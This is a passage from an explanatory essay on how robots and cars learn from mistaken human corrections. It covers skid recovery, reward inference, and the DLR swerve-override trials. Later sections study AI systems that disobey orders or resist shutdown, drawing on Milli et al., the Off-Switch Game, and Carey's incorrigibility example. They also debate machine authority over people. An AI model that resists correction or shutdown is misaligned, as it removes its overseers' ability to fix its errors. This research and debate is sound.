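SiLRI lost more because it leans on imitation wherever people agree. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, noticed that operators hanging up a decorative knot all picked it up in much the same way but varied a good deal in the parts that needed precision. They took agreement as a sign that people knew what they were doing, and built it into a limit on the policy:

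distance from the average human action ≤ κ × spread of the human actions

The constant κ sets how strict the limit is. Where people's corrections vary, the limit is loose and the robot learns mainly from reward. SiLRI reached 90 percent success in at most half the time a leading earlier method needed.

*BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea separately to each part of an action, since a person might be consistent about where to move a gripper but inconsistent about how to turn it. Across four tasks, BEE averaged 91.2 percent success, compared with 57.5 percent for a method that uses corrections without this distinction and 42.1 percent for one that doesn't use corrections.

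Both methods would go wrong on the ice. If nearly every driver turns the wheel about 90 degrees left, with a spread of 10 degrees, while their use of the pedals varies widely, then with κ at 2 the limit would hold the steering between 70 and 110 degrees left. The car could discover a better way to use the pedals, but training would keep pulling it away from the steering that works. Drivers can agree just as closely on a false belief as on a true one, so a designer can't tell from the spread of their corrections whether the belief is true, and somebody has to look at the results.

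### What the trials cost

With only the two manoeuvres to choose from, the three readings of the takeover come out as follows.

| Reading | What the car ends up doing | Safe recoveries per 100 slides |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the action | Turns into the bend | 20 |
| Penalise what the car was doing | Turns into the bend | 20 |
| Try the action, keep it if it works | Tries turning in, then returns to steering away | 70, once the trials are over |

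The last row leaves out the spins that happen during the trials. If the car tries each manoeuvre ten times, the better one succeeds more often in about 99 of 100 such tests. But ten trials of the driver's idea cause eight spins on average, where the machine's own manoeuvre would have caused three. When the success rates are closer, the car needs far more trials to tell them apart. To have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a 70 percent success rate from a 60 percent one, at the usual standard of significance, it would need about 350 trials of each manoeuvre.

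Copying avoids these trials, and it works better when the person is nearly always right. Suppose that one of two manoeuvres works 70 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, but nobody knows which rate belongs to the driver's choice. The car either copies the driver from the start or tries each manoeuvre ten times and keeps the one that worked more often. Over 1,000 slides, copying gives more safe recoveries on average only if the driver is right in more than about 98 percent of such cases. Over 50 slides, the threshold drops to about 79 percent, because the car has fewer slides left in which to use what it learned.

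In that sum, a spin during the trials counts as no worse than a later one. A spin does almost no harm in a simulator, but even one may be unacceptable in traffic. Even for robot arms, Zhao and colleagues, who built BEE, say free exploration takes far too much time and causes far too much wear on the hardware. A car maker would have to run the trials in simulation or on a closed track and let the road cars use only what had passed. It would also need to record what the car was about to do at each takeover, because otherwise there would be nothing to compare the driver's action with.

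Even when failures do little harm, trials are useful only with a trustworthy measure of success. Random errors in the measure are tolerable. If the car's success detector were wrong 20 percent of the time, the two success rates would appear to be 62 and 32 percent. The machine's manoeuvre would still score higher, though it would take more trials to be sure. Errors that favour one manoeuvre are much worse. A detector that checked the car one second after the takeover, when a good recovery still looked like a car leaving the road, might score the driver's turn higher, and more trials would only increase confidence in that wrong result.

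Mo and colleagues found that robots tended to do better on tasks where success was easy to recognise than on those where it was ambiguous. When nobody can reliably tell a good result from a bad one, as with some answers from AI models, trying out a correction doesn't show whether it helped.

An accurate measure can also miss something important. One of Mo and colleagues' robots was rewarded for pressing a bell. People stepped in to make it press from above, because a push from the side could tip the bell over. A policy trained without these preferences tried to make contact quickly and often moved sideways close to the bell. The people's corrections would have seemed like a waste of time if they were judged only by whether the robot pressed the bell.

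## Inferring the goal behind a mistaken correction

Like the people who corrected the bell-pressing robot, the driver on the icy bend has a sensible aim, but turning left won't achieve it. With reward inference, the machine estimates what the driver wanted and then looks for its own way to do it, whereas Q-OIL would try out the driver's action.

### Slips and false beliefs

A learner can't get from an action to a goal without some assumption about how people choose actions. The usual one is that people act well, apart from random slips:

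probability of an action ∝ exp(β × value of that action for the person's goal)

The number β describes how reliable the person is. At β = 0 they act at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best action. If one action is worth 1 and the other 0, a β of about 2.2 means they choose the better one 90 percent of the time.

Errors caused by false beliefs, unlike random slips, don't tend to cancel out over many observations. Suppose someone steers a cart with two keys, "left" and "right", towards a goal that is equally likely to be on either side. People press the key they think will move the cart towards their goal 90 percent of the time. The keys work as labelled, but 80 percent of people believe the keys are reversed.

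| What the person believes | Share of people | Chance of pressing "left" if the goal is left | Chance of pressing "left" if the goal is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys are reversed | 80% | 10% | 90% |
| The keys work as labelled | 20% | 90% | 10% |
| Everyone together | 100% | 26% | 74% |

When the person presses "left", the probability that they want to go right is therefore 74 percent. A learner that assumes the person's beliefs are correct assigns a 90 percent probability to the left goal.

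More presses make that learner worse. If the same person presses "left" again, its probability for the left goal rises to about 99 percent. The learner that allows for false beliefs raises its probability for the right goal from 74 to 79 percent, but can never go above 80 percent, because every press depends on the same uncertain belief.

Watching the person pursue a known goal helps more. Suppose they had earlier pressed "left" when someone asked them to go right. The probability that they believe the keys are reversed rises from 80 to 97 percent, and a later press of "left" makes it 88 percent likely that they want to go right.

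### Working out what a person believes

Reddy and colleagues built a method on this idea of watching people pursue known goals. Ordinary software for learning dynamics compares each action with its result. That doesn't work for beliefs, because nobody can record the result a person expected. The method works backwards from the actions:

1. Record what people do in several tasks whose goals are known.
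2. Search for the dynamics under which those actions would have been most sensible, using the formula for people who act well apart from slips.
3. When the person acts in a new task, use these believed dynamics to estimate the next state they expected.
4. Take the real action whose result comes closest to that state.

If the person with the reversed keys presses "left", the machine moves the cart right. It doesn't need to infer the person's final destination.

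The second step requires data from more than one task. If a person only ever steers towards one target, their behaviour is consistent with the absurd belief that every action leads straight there. With several targets, a single set of beliefs has to explain all the behaviour, which rules that belief out.

Reddy and colleagues also tried limiting the search to beliefs in which each action has a result that some real action could produce. In a simulated grid world, this could help when the user confused the keys in the same way everywhere, but the effect varied when the confusion changed from place to place.

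Another simulated user believed the arrow keys set an object's speed, when they actually set its acceleration. This user kept overshooting the target and oscillating around it, much like a pilot in a PIO, although the cause was a false belief. The algorithm correctly inferred that the user was ignoring inertia. With its help, the user tended to go straight to the target.

### Twelve people landing a spacecraft

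Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land between flags. After 9 to 18 practice rounds, each person played 45 rounds with the translation and 45 without, in an order that varied between people. The flags could be in nine places, so there were nine tasks with known goals.

The researchers drew 100 random settings of the game's physics and looked for those that best explained how people played without assistance. People seemed to act as though the game ran more slowly than it did. They often crashed into the ground, as if they had underestimated gravity.

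With the translation, participants landed successfully more often and crashed less (p < 0.0001 for both). On a seven-point scale, their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Their agreement with "My actions were carried out" did not fall, even though the system replaced some of their actions.

The study is good evidence that the translation helped, but weaker evidence that it recovered what people believed. The assisted lander moved 30 percent more slowly on average, which would help any player. A player who understands the physics but reacts late may also act much like one who expects a slower game. A designer should therefore measure reaction times before attributing errors to beliefs.

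This method would be harder to use for skids. It assumes that the machine has an accurate model of the real dynamics, but a car on ice may not have an accurate estimate of its grip. It also assumes that the person's beliefs stay the same, but a driver may learn during the slide. In the continuous tasks, the believed dynamics had at most seven adjustable numbers, and modeling a driver's beliefs about ice may take more.

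Recorded skids would make it easier to find tasks with known goals, because almost every driver in a skid wants to stay on the road. A simulator could add other tasks, such as steering through bends in both directions and avoiding an obstacle.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Suppose everybody with the two keys wants to go right and 80 percent believe the keys are reversed. They press "left" 74 percent of the time. If everybody instead wants to go left and only 20 percent believe the keys are reversed, they also press "left" 74 percent of the time. We could not distinguish these two populations even with a million first presses from different people.

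*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that this problem is general. It describes a person by a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns that reward into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's false beliefs and biases. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward, because a planner could ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour. So even a machine that knew what a person would do in every possible situation could not rule out any reward.

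The natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation, but some very simple explanations are useless. Here are three for the driver on the ice:

- The driver wants nothing in particular and just turns left.
- The driver wants to turn left whenever the tail slides out, and does so perfectly.
- The driver wants to avoid turning left in a slide, and fails every time.

Each of these explanations fits the driver's behaviour exactly and is barely more complex than a plain description of it. The realistic explanation, that the driver wants to stay on the road but misjudges ice, has to specify how the driver misjudges it. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds very little complexity, so we can't use simplicity to tell what a person wants from its exact opposite.

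Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward fits, but their claim about simplicity is less firm. The length of a description depends on the programming language, and they rely mostly on examples to argue that realistic explanations are complex. The difficulty also shows up in practice. When Reddy and colleagues tested a method that estimates rewards and beliefs together, it did better than chance but much worse than fitting the beliefs first on known tasks.

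Armstrong and Mindermann give a poker example in which the same action could serve opposite goals. Alice has a full house, so she will almost certainly win unless Bob has four tens. Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, meaning she stays in and the two compare hands. She may want the money and judge from the odds that her cards will win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he will.

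To choose between such explanations, a learner needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want, or what counts as acting reasonably, that can't be learned from observation alone. People make them constantly, as when they assume that a driver who spun off the road didn't mean to. A designer has to make them too, and should write them down so that other people can challenge them.

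### What extra information helps

The most direct way to infer the goal behind a mistaken correction is to use a task with a known goal. This still relies on the normative assumption that people are trying to do what the researcher asked. That assumption is usually safe in a game, but less so on a commute, where many drivers override the car to go faster.

A designer can also look at situations where the person's beliefs are probably correct. If Alice could see Bob's cards, her next decision would be much better evidence of what she wants. Likewise, drivers on dry roads nearly always understand how the car will respond and steer to stay in their lane. It is reasonable to assume they still want to stay on the road when it freezes.

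Another source of evidence is what the person has been able to see. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) describes a system that inferred a person's beliefs by passively monitoring the person in a household. It assumed that the person perceives everything perfectly and recognises objects as the robot does, which is a lot to assume of a frightened driver. But even a rough version could help explain a takeover. If a camera in the car showed that the driver had been looking down until a second before the takeover, that would suggest the driver might not have known that the tail had slid out.

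Sometimes the machine can check whether the person's belief is true. *BASIS* (2026), a test of whether AI agents notice false beliefs behind requests, gives an example from programming. A user's program stops with an error because it can't find a package, a bundle of ready-made code. The package is installed, but the program is running in a different environment, which has its own set of packages. The user concludes that the package is missing and asks the agent to reinstall it. Reinstalling it would follow the request but leave the error in place. An agent that assumes the user wants a working program can check which environment is active before it installs anything.

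If there is time, asking the person is often even easier. Someone who explains that they pressed "left" to make the cart go right reveals both their goal and their belief about the controls. The driver can't explain much during a slide, but could answer a question once the car has stopped.

### Corrections the robot cannot explain

Every goal in the learner's list may be wrong. A robot that isn't programmed to consider a cup's angle can't infer that someone wants the cup upright. It may interpret a push meant to straighten the cup as a correction to its height.

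*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) dealt with this by having the robot estimate β, instead of fixing it in advance, and called the estimate situational confidence. If people look unreliable under every goal the robot knows, the robot probably doesn't understand what they want.

For a push on a robot arm, the estimate depends on wasted effort:

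confidence = constant ÷ (size of the push² − size of the smallest push with the same effect²)

"Effect" here covers only the things the robot knows about. Suppose it knows only about the cup's height, and someone pushes with 4 units of force downwards and 3 sideways, a total of 5. A downward push of 4 would have changed the height just as much, so the difference between the squared forces is 25 − 16 = 9. With only 1 unit sideways, the difference would be 17 − 16 = 1, and the confidence would be nine times as high. The robot then changes its estimate of the person's goal by the usual amount if it is sure it can explain the push, less if it is unsure, and not at all if it is sure it can't.

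In a study with 12 people, a robot arm carried a cup either too high above the table or at the wrong angle. In half the tasks, the robot knew about the feature that needed correcting, and estimating confidence made no significant difference to how closely its movement matched the one people were teaching. In the other half, the robot didn't know about the feature, and estimating confidence gave a significantly better match than always learning at full strength (p = 0.001). People also reported less unintended learning, such as the robot changing parts of the task that had been fine.

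The method does discount valid corrections, and this study depended on that. People were right to straighten the cup, but the robot had no representation of angles, so it couldn't learn what they wanted. Discounting their pushes kept it from learning something false about the height, but it still didn't learn to hold the cup upright.

Low confidence can mean that the robot's list of goals is incomplete, that the person pushed clumsily, or that the person misunderstands the robot. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell an incomplete list from a wrong model of how people act. They suggest that a robot working jointly with someone could stop and ask, while one helping a person nearby could dismiss the correction and carry on. Asking seems the better default wherever stopping is safe. If the robot has to carry on, it should at least save the correction, because the same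 unexplained push from several people would suggest that a goal is missing.

A robot can also confidently infer the wrong goal. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide the robot arm so that the cup stayed away from their bodies. The robot's model included a laptop but not the people's bodies. Some of the paths also avoided the laptop, and from one of them the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop.

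False beliefs can cause the same problem. For the people who want to go right but press "left" 74 percent of the time, a learner that assumes their beliefs are correct would estimate β at about 1.0 instead of 2.2. It would treat them as somewhat careless people who want to go left. Situational confidence is therefore a useful check for missing goals, but it can't replace an estimate of what people believe.

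### Corrections that make sense only together

A valid correction can also look wrong when it is one part of a longer repair. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) studied two robot arms carrying a bag of groceries to the wrong place on a table. People could push only one arm at a time, so to redirect the bag they had to squeeze or stretch it a little with the first push and restore its shape with the next. A robot that interpreted the first push alone would conclude that they didn't care about the bag's shape.

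Li and colleagues instead scored the whole sequence of pushes. For each possible goal, they added up how good the robot's path was after each push, giving more weight to later paths, and subtracted the person's effort. They then compared the total with the best achievable score for that goal.

Nine people corrected the arms five times each, and the learner had to identify their goal from three candidates.

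| What the learner used | Correct goal |
|---|---|
| The whole sequence of corrections | 82% |
| Each correction separately | 31% |
| Only the final path | 53% |

Guessing would be right 33 percent of the time, so interpreting the pushes separately was no better than chance. Accuracy varied a lot between people, but the gap was large. The same problem could arise with a skilled driver who corrects a skid by steering right and then straightening the wheel. A car that interpreted those movements separately might treat the second as a sign that the first was a mistake.

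### What the timing reveals

The timing of a correction can also help identify the person's goal. Wang and colleagues tested this with their block-placing robot, using 3,585 corrections. They trained a network to predict when people would intervene, given the robot's movement and a goal. They could then estimate, for each possible goal, how likely a person with that goal would have been to intervene at that moment.

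The researchers combined this timing with where the person took hold of the arm and which way they first moved it. This located the goal better than timing alone or position and direction alone, as long as they left out corrections from the last tenth of the robot's movement. When they included those corrections, adding timing made the estimate worse. Timing also didn't help once the person had let go, because people usually released the arm very close to the hole they wanted. Timing is therefore most useful early in a correction, when a robot could start helping before the person has finished.

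The network predicted interventions better without the distance to the goal as an input. This suggests that people paid more attention to how the arm was moving than to how far it still had to go.

Wang and Fitzgerald's later study of temporal preferences tested how much a robot can learn from behaviour before and after the takeover. In early tests, comparing the corrected path with the planned one, point by point, located the goal more accurately. Comparing successive moments before the takeover predicted when the person would step in with an average error about a fifth smaller.

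A model that used both kinds of comparison did about as well on each task as the better kind alone, and it worked for people whose corrections it had not been trained on. Shuffling the order of the moments before the takeover made forecasts worse for five of the six models compared, so the order in which the robot's behaviour seemed to get better or worse was useful for prediction. Wang and Fitzgerald tested only predictions and have not yet used the learned preferences to control a robot.

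In the block task, the goal was uncertain, but people could see fairly well how the arm behaved. On ice, the goal is almost certain but the driver's beliefs are uncertain, so a designer could use timing to estimate those beliefs instead. Suppose half of all drivers misunderstand skids and interrupt 80 percent of sound recoveries, while the other half interrupt 20 percent. An interruption then raises the probability that the driver misunderstands skids from 50 to 80 percent. A designer would have to measure those rates first, because a driver who understands skids may still grab the wheel out of fright.

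## Whether the machine should obey a harmful correction

A car might infer from earlier takeovers that its driver probably misunderstands skids. During a skid, it still has well under a second to decide what to do with the driver's steering. Engineers have tested this choice in swerves around an obstacle, a simpler emergency than a skid on ice.

### Ignoring the driver's hands

Hesse, Schieben and colleagues describe three experiments at DLR, the German aerospace centre, in *Interaction design for automation initiated steering manoeuvres for collision avoidance*. In each, a car steered itself around an obstacle that appeared too late for braking alone to prevent a collision. In earlier tests in the same European project, drivers had worked against such swerves, either by countersteering or just by gripping the wheel.

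Each experiment also included a false alarm, in which the car swerved for no reason. The researchers counted a false alarm as controlled if the car moved less than 0.85 metres sideways, which kept it in its lane.

In the first experiment, 40 people drove a simulator at 100 km/h along a country road until a vehicle appeared 2.1 seconds ahead. Ten got no help, and all of them hit it. For the other 30, a motor turned the steering wheel left with a torque of up to 9.9 newton-metres, roughly what a five-kilogram weight hanging from the rim would exert. Twelve of them missed the vehicle, but the other 18 hit it because the motor was too weak to overcome their grip. In the false alarm, when there was oncoming traffic in the left lane, 20 of the 30 couldn't stop the motor in time and left their lane.

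Some drivers got a warning first. Of the ten who felt two small tugs on the wheel in the direction of the swerve, six controlled the false alarm, compared with one of the ten who heard a beep. With groups this small, the difference is borderline significant (p ≈ 0.03 one-sided, 0.06 two-sided).

In the second experiment, 45 people drove a real car on a test track, believing they were there to try out a new steering system. The car had steer-by-wire, so a computer passed the driver's steering to the front wheels and could ignore it. While they were driving at 50 km/h, an obstacle appeared that covered half the lane. One group of 15 had no help. For another 15, the car began to swerve 1.6 seconds before it would have hit the obstacle by turning the steering wheel, which the driver could overrule. For the last 15, the car also swerved, but the computer ignored the steering wheel for the first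 half-second. Drivers could regain control by countersteering during the next 0.3 seconds, and after that they regained it automatically.

Everyone in the first two groups hit the obstacle. They had braked and hardly steered, and those with a swerving car ended up only 9 centimetres further to the side than those with no help. Of the 15 drivers whose input the car ignored, 14 avoided the obstacle.

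The result reversed in the false-alarm test, which the researchers ran at 30 km/h for safety. All 15 drivers who could overrule the car stayed in their lane, moving 0.17 metres sideways on average. All 15 who could not overrule it left their lane, moving an average of 1.82 metres. Drivers who could overrule the car were able to cancel a necessary swerve as well as a false one, which explains both of their results.

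In the third experiment, Hesse and colleagues tried to get both benefits. On the track, drivers had turned the wheel less than 22 degrees against a justified swerve and more than 22 degrees against a false one. Back in the simulator at 100 km/h, the car now ignored the driver's steering until the driver countersteered by more than 22 degrees. In the real emergency, 37 of 42 drivers avoided the collision, compared with none of the 15 who had no help. In the false alarm, all 42 left their lane, whether or not they had felt a warning first.

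| Who controlled the steering | Avoided a real collision | Controlled a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Driver against a strong motor (simulator) | 12 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Driver could overrule the car (track) | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Car ignored the driver for 0.5 seconds (track) | 14 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Car ignored the driver up to 22 degrees (simulator) | 37 of 42 | 0 of 42 |

The drivers in the third experiment recognised the false alarm. They all took back control, and they moved 1.7 to 2 metres sideways, compared with about 3 metres in the real emergency. But on average they needed about 0.7 seconds to do it.

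A rough calculation shows why that was too long. Suppose the car accelerates sideways at 3.5 m/s² until the driver regains control, and the driver then takes equally long to stop the sideways movement. With a reaction time of t seconds, the car moves 3.5 × t² metres sideways in total. That is 1.7 metres for a reaction time of 0.7 seconds and 0.88 metres for 0.5 seconds, both over the limit. Hesse and colleagues also concluded that even a half-second reaction would be too slow. A better threshold than 22 degrees would therefore hardly help, because the car uses up the margin before most people react.

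### When ignoring the driver pays

Since no design gave both benefits, the choice depends on how often the car is right to swerve and on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the share of swerves that are justified, C the cost of a collision and D the cost of leaving the lane. Going by the track results, ignoring the driver pays if

p × (14/15) × C > (1 − p) × D

If a collision and a lane departure are equally bad, p has to be above about 52 percent. If the departure is ten times as bad, p has to be above about 91 percent, and if it is a tenth as bad, 10 percent is enough.

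The ratio varies from road to road. On a country road, leaving the lane can mean a head-on collision at full speed, while a driver who stays in the lane and hits something ahead has at least been braking. On a motorway with an empty lane alongside, a needless swerve may only frighten people. So a car that could reliably tell whether the next lane was clear might be right to ignore its driver in some places but not in others.

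These thresholds are rough. With 15 people in a group, the true share of collisions avoided could be between about 68 percent and nearly 100 percent. At the low end, the first two thresholds rise to 59 and 94 percent. The track experiment also tested real alarms at 50 km/h and false ones at 30 km/h, so the calculation combines results from somewhat different situations.

Even a 91 percent standard is hard to meet when real emergencies are rare. Suppose a driver meets an emergency that calls for an automatic swerve once every 200,000 kilometres, and the car catches every one. For 91 percent of its swerves to be right, the car can swerve needlessly only about once every two million kilometres. Hesse and colleagues thought a system like theirs would need to be extremely reliable, and they doubted whether drivers could control a false swerve at all in such situations.

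The same calculation applies to the icy bend. There, the car's own manoeuvre ends the slide in 70 cases out of 100 and the driver's in 20, so ignoring the driver saves 50 more cars in 100 if the road really is icy. Suppose the car sometimes mistakes a dry road for ice, and that its manoeuvre then takes it off the road 90 times in 100, compared with 5 if the driver steers. In those cases, ignoring the driver loses 85 more cars in 100. To save more cars than it loses, the car would have to be right about the ice in more than 63 percent of the cases where it ignored the driver.

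### What an obedient robot gives up

A carmaker can estimate p by testing, but a robot that is still learning what someone wants can't look up how often it is right to disobey. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied that case mathematically. They thought a self-driving car should certainly give way to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

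In Milli and colleagues' model, a person who knows what they want gives a robot an order at each step. The robot doesn't know what the person wants, but it can learn from the orders and decide each time whether to obey. The robot's "autonomy advantage" is the extra value it gains over a robot that always obeys.

Suppose a passenger always prefers the quiet road to the fast one, but names the wrong road one morning in five. If the robot starts by treating either preference as equally likely, then after one order there is an 80 percent chance that the passenger prefers the road named, so the robot obeys. After ten mornings, with eight orders for the quiet road and two for the fast one, the odds that the passenger prefers the quiet road are 4,096 to 1. If the next order is for the fast road, the odds are still 1,024 to 1, and the robot takes the quiet road. A robot that always obeys takes the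 preferred road on 80 percent of mornings, while a robot that learns from the orders eventually does so on nearly all of them.

A robot that always picks the action with the highest expected value, given every order so far, can't do worse on average than one that always obeys, because obeying is among its options. Milli and colleagues prove that the best robot obeys every order only if the person never makes a mistake. The less reliable the person, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, but the gain takes longer to reach because unreliable orders carry less information.

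All this assumes that the robot has a correct model of the person, including how they make mistakes. One simple learner, however, picks the goal that makes the orders so far most probable and ignores any prior belief about what people want. It can be wrong about how often a person makes mistakes and still take the same actions, because that error changes the size of its estimate but not its direction.

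That protection covers only random slips, because the model treats human error as random. A person's false belief can reverse the direction of the estimate, so on the icy bend a car that allowed only for slips would obey the driver. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people aren't just noisy and say researchers should study other models of people.

### How a missing goal makes a robot too stubborn

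A robot can also fail to consider something its passenger cares about. Suppose three roads take 20, 30 and 40 minutes, and the robot considers only journey time. A passenger who gets carsick orders the 30-minute road because it has no bends. The robot can explain an order for the shortest or longest road as a preference for less or more travel time, but neither preference makes the middle road the best choice. So it treats the order as a mistake and refuses it, even on the first morning.

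In simulations with ten actions and ten things the person cared about, robots that failed to consider some of those things obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots that considered irrelevant things as well obeyed more than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed. So a designer should give the robot too many things to consider rather than too few.

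Milli and colleagues also suggest a test for missing goals. The robot obeys every order in a first batch and checks, for each one, whether it would have obeyed if that had been the first order it ever received. For the simple learner, the answer should nearly always be yes, since it obeys any first order that some goal on its list can explain. If the answer is often no, a goal is probably missing from the list, and the robot should keep obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than the simple learner without the test when goals were missing, and about as well when none were.

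The carsick passenger's order would rightly fail the test, but the driver's turn on the ice would pass, because a wish to spin explains it perfectly. Like situational confidence, this test therefore fails to detect false beliefs.

Although their theorems favour a robot that sometimes disobeys, Milli and colleagues recommend erring towards obedience for now. They consider it almost certain that a robot's model of human preferences will be wrong somewhere, and they warn that the "autonomy advantage can easily become the rebellion regret" when it is. In the long run they want robots that decide intelligently when to follow orders. Their recommendation depends on how good the models are, so better models would weaken it.

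### Letting someone reach the off switch

*The Off-Switch Game*, a 2017 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, asks the narrower question of whether a robot has any reason to let a person switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. Switching off is worth 0, and the robot isn't sure whether the action is worth more or less than that to the person.

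If the person never errs, waiting is never worse than the other two choices, because the person lets good actions through and stops bad ones. If the person does err, the robot's obedience depends on how uncertain the robot is and how rational the person is, as Milli and colleagues summarise the result.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a good action is worth 1, a bad one is worth −3, and the person makes the wrong decision about either kind with probability e.

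| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting alone | Value of waiting | Waiting is better if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.90 − 1.20e | 25% |
| 99% | 0.96 | 0.99 − 1.02e | 3% |

A robot that is 90 percent confident in its planned action should still obey a person who is wrong almost a quarter of the time. If it is 99 percent confident, even a 5 percent error rate is too high, and the robot does better by going ahead.

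Ryan Carey's reply, *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), concerns robots that are overconfident because of a programming mistake. Suppose an action is as likely to be bad as good, but a bug makes the robot 99 percent sure that it is good. A person who errs 5 percent of the time tells the robot to stop. The order lowers the robot's estimate only to 84 percent, so it still calculates a positive expected value, about 0.36, and continues. Without the bug, the same order would have lowered the estimate to 5 percent and the robot would have stopped.

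The person's order was right, and the robot dismissed it because of the fault the person was trying to limit. Carey showed that similar errors can remove a robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command. He argued for systems whose shutdown depends on weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works, rather than on all of the robot's beliefs about human goals being correct.

In the game, switching off always has the same harmless result. That is a reasonable assumption for a robot arm, which can usually stop where it is, but not for a car in a slide or an aircraft in a stall. If the automation switches off then, somebody else has to complete the recovery, and they may do it badly. Designers can therefore let people stop a system much more freely than they let them steer it. Giving the system a safe way to stop also makes it less risky to obey people who may be wrong.

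### The argument over authority

Carey's point suggests a reason to leave people in charge even though this sometimes does harm. A machine with good judgement gets a worse result each time it defers to a mistaken person, but one with bad judgement may do far more damage by refusing correction. If nobody can tell from outside which kind they have, deference protects against the larger harm. Suppose resistance by a flawed machine would do a thousand times as much harm as needless deference by a sound one. Deference is then the better policy as soon as the chance of a flaw exceeds about one in a thousand.

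Anthropic published a constitution in January 2026 describing how its Claude models should act and why. Anthropic wants Claude to generally put safety first when aims conflict, even ahead of ethics. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. Anthropic gives safety this priority because a model may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values, possibly without knowing it. Claude may object, or decline to help with something it thinks is wrong, but it should not deceive people or resist being shut down or retrained. Anthropic accepts that this rules out resistance even where resistance would have been right.

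Responsibility is another reason. Hesse and colleagues asked whether the law allows a system to disconnect the driver, and who would be at fault for an accident if the system intervened. A driver who has no control over the car can hardly be held responsible for where it goes.

But obeying a harmful correction can hurt people too. All 15 drivers on the DLR track who could overrule the car drove into the obstacle. They braked and held on, cancelling a manoeuvre that most of them would probably have been glad of a minute later. Their reaction was a reflex rather than the kind of judgement people usually want to protect, so it shouldn't count as an exercise of human authority. A driver could exercise authority more meaningfully by choosing beforehand a car that will ignore their steering for half a second.

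Deference also gives authority to whoever holds the controls, including the child in Milli and colleagues' example or somebody who means harm. The better the machine is, the more is lost when it defers. If the current phase of AI development is the justification for deference, the policy needs some account of when that phase ends. Otherwise it will keep causing deaths after the reason for it has gone.

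These objections seem to succeed for a narrow manoeuvre. A carmaker can trigger the swerve thousands of times, count the false alarms, and find out whether p is above the threshold for a given kind of road. Until then, the argument supports both sides, because the car overrode the 15 drivers who left their lane in the false alarm, even though they had judged the situation correctly.

The arguments for letting a car override its driver are much weaker when applied to a general AI model. Nobody can list the situations in which such a model might refuse a correction, let alone sample them to find out how often refusing would be right. People also gave the car permission in advance to ignore the wheel for half a second, and they can withdraw that permission by switching the feature off or having the maker change it. A model that resisted retraining would prevent people from fixing its mistakes,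 which might include the decision to resist.

### What the UN rules allow

UN Regulation 157 gives cars limited permission to disobey a harmful correction. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Under the version that took effect in January 2023, the driver can normally override the system. Steering overrides it once it exceeds a set force and duration, and the threshold depends partly on whether the driver is paying attention. Braking harder than the system also overrides it.

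The regulation makes two exceptions that matter here:

- If the system detects an imminent risk of collision due to the driver's input, it may reduce or suppress the effect of that input on any control.
- During an emergency manoeuvre, it may delay switching off until the imminent risk of collision has passed.

Both exceptions allow suppression but do not require it. The first would fit a driver who steers towards a car alongside. It fits the DLR drivers less well, because the obstacle was there before they gripped the wheel. The second looks closer to their case. Neither clearly covers a driver who is about to spin on an empty road, where there may be nothing to hit.

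Later amendments do not seem to have changed this. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), which tracks amendments, summarises four supplements up to June 2025, and none of the summaries mentions suppression. Ordinary driver assistance comes under a separate rule, UN Regulation 171. Its text on EUR-Lex, the European Union's law database, describes drivers as always responsible for controlling the vehicle.

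A UN forum approved a broader regulation for automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). It is not yet in force. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) lists a supplement, prepared for a vote in June, that would exempt lane-keeping systems from Regulation 157 if they have approval under the new regulation.

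According to GlobalAutoRegs, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the road-safety group ETSC proposed in October 2026 to change the new regulation so that a car gives up control gradually as the driver takes over. The car could increase its own control again if the handover was making it respond unsafely. A gradual handover would let drivers feel how the car responds before they have full control. But the car would need a good test of what is unsafe. If it judged by the side-slip angle alone, it might take back control from a skilled driver halfway through a countersteer.

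Regulation 157 also requires the car to log each time it reduces or suppresses a driver's input. The minimum record is the type of event, the reason where one applies, the date, the time to within a second, and the software version. This shows that the car overrode the driver, but not whether it was right to. Drivers often start to act less than a tenth of a second before assistance switches off, so times recorded to within a second can't establish whether the driver or the car acted first. A maker that wants to know its own value of p should also save the driver's steering and braking, the car's planned path, and what its sensors detected at the time.

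## Retraining people or changing the controls

A designer can stop a harmful correction by overriding the driver, or can leave the driver in charge and change what happens when they turn the wheel. On the icy bend, we could either teach drivers to turn right or build a car that doesn't spin when they turn left. Countries have tried both on real roads for decades.

### Skid courses and crash rates

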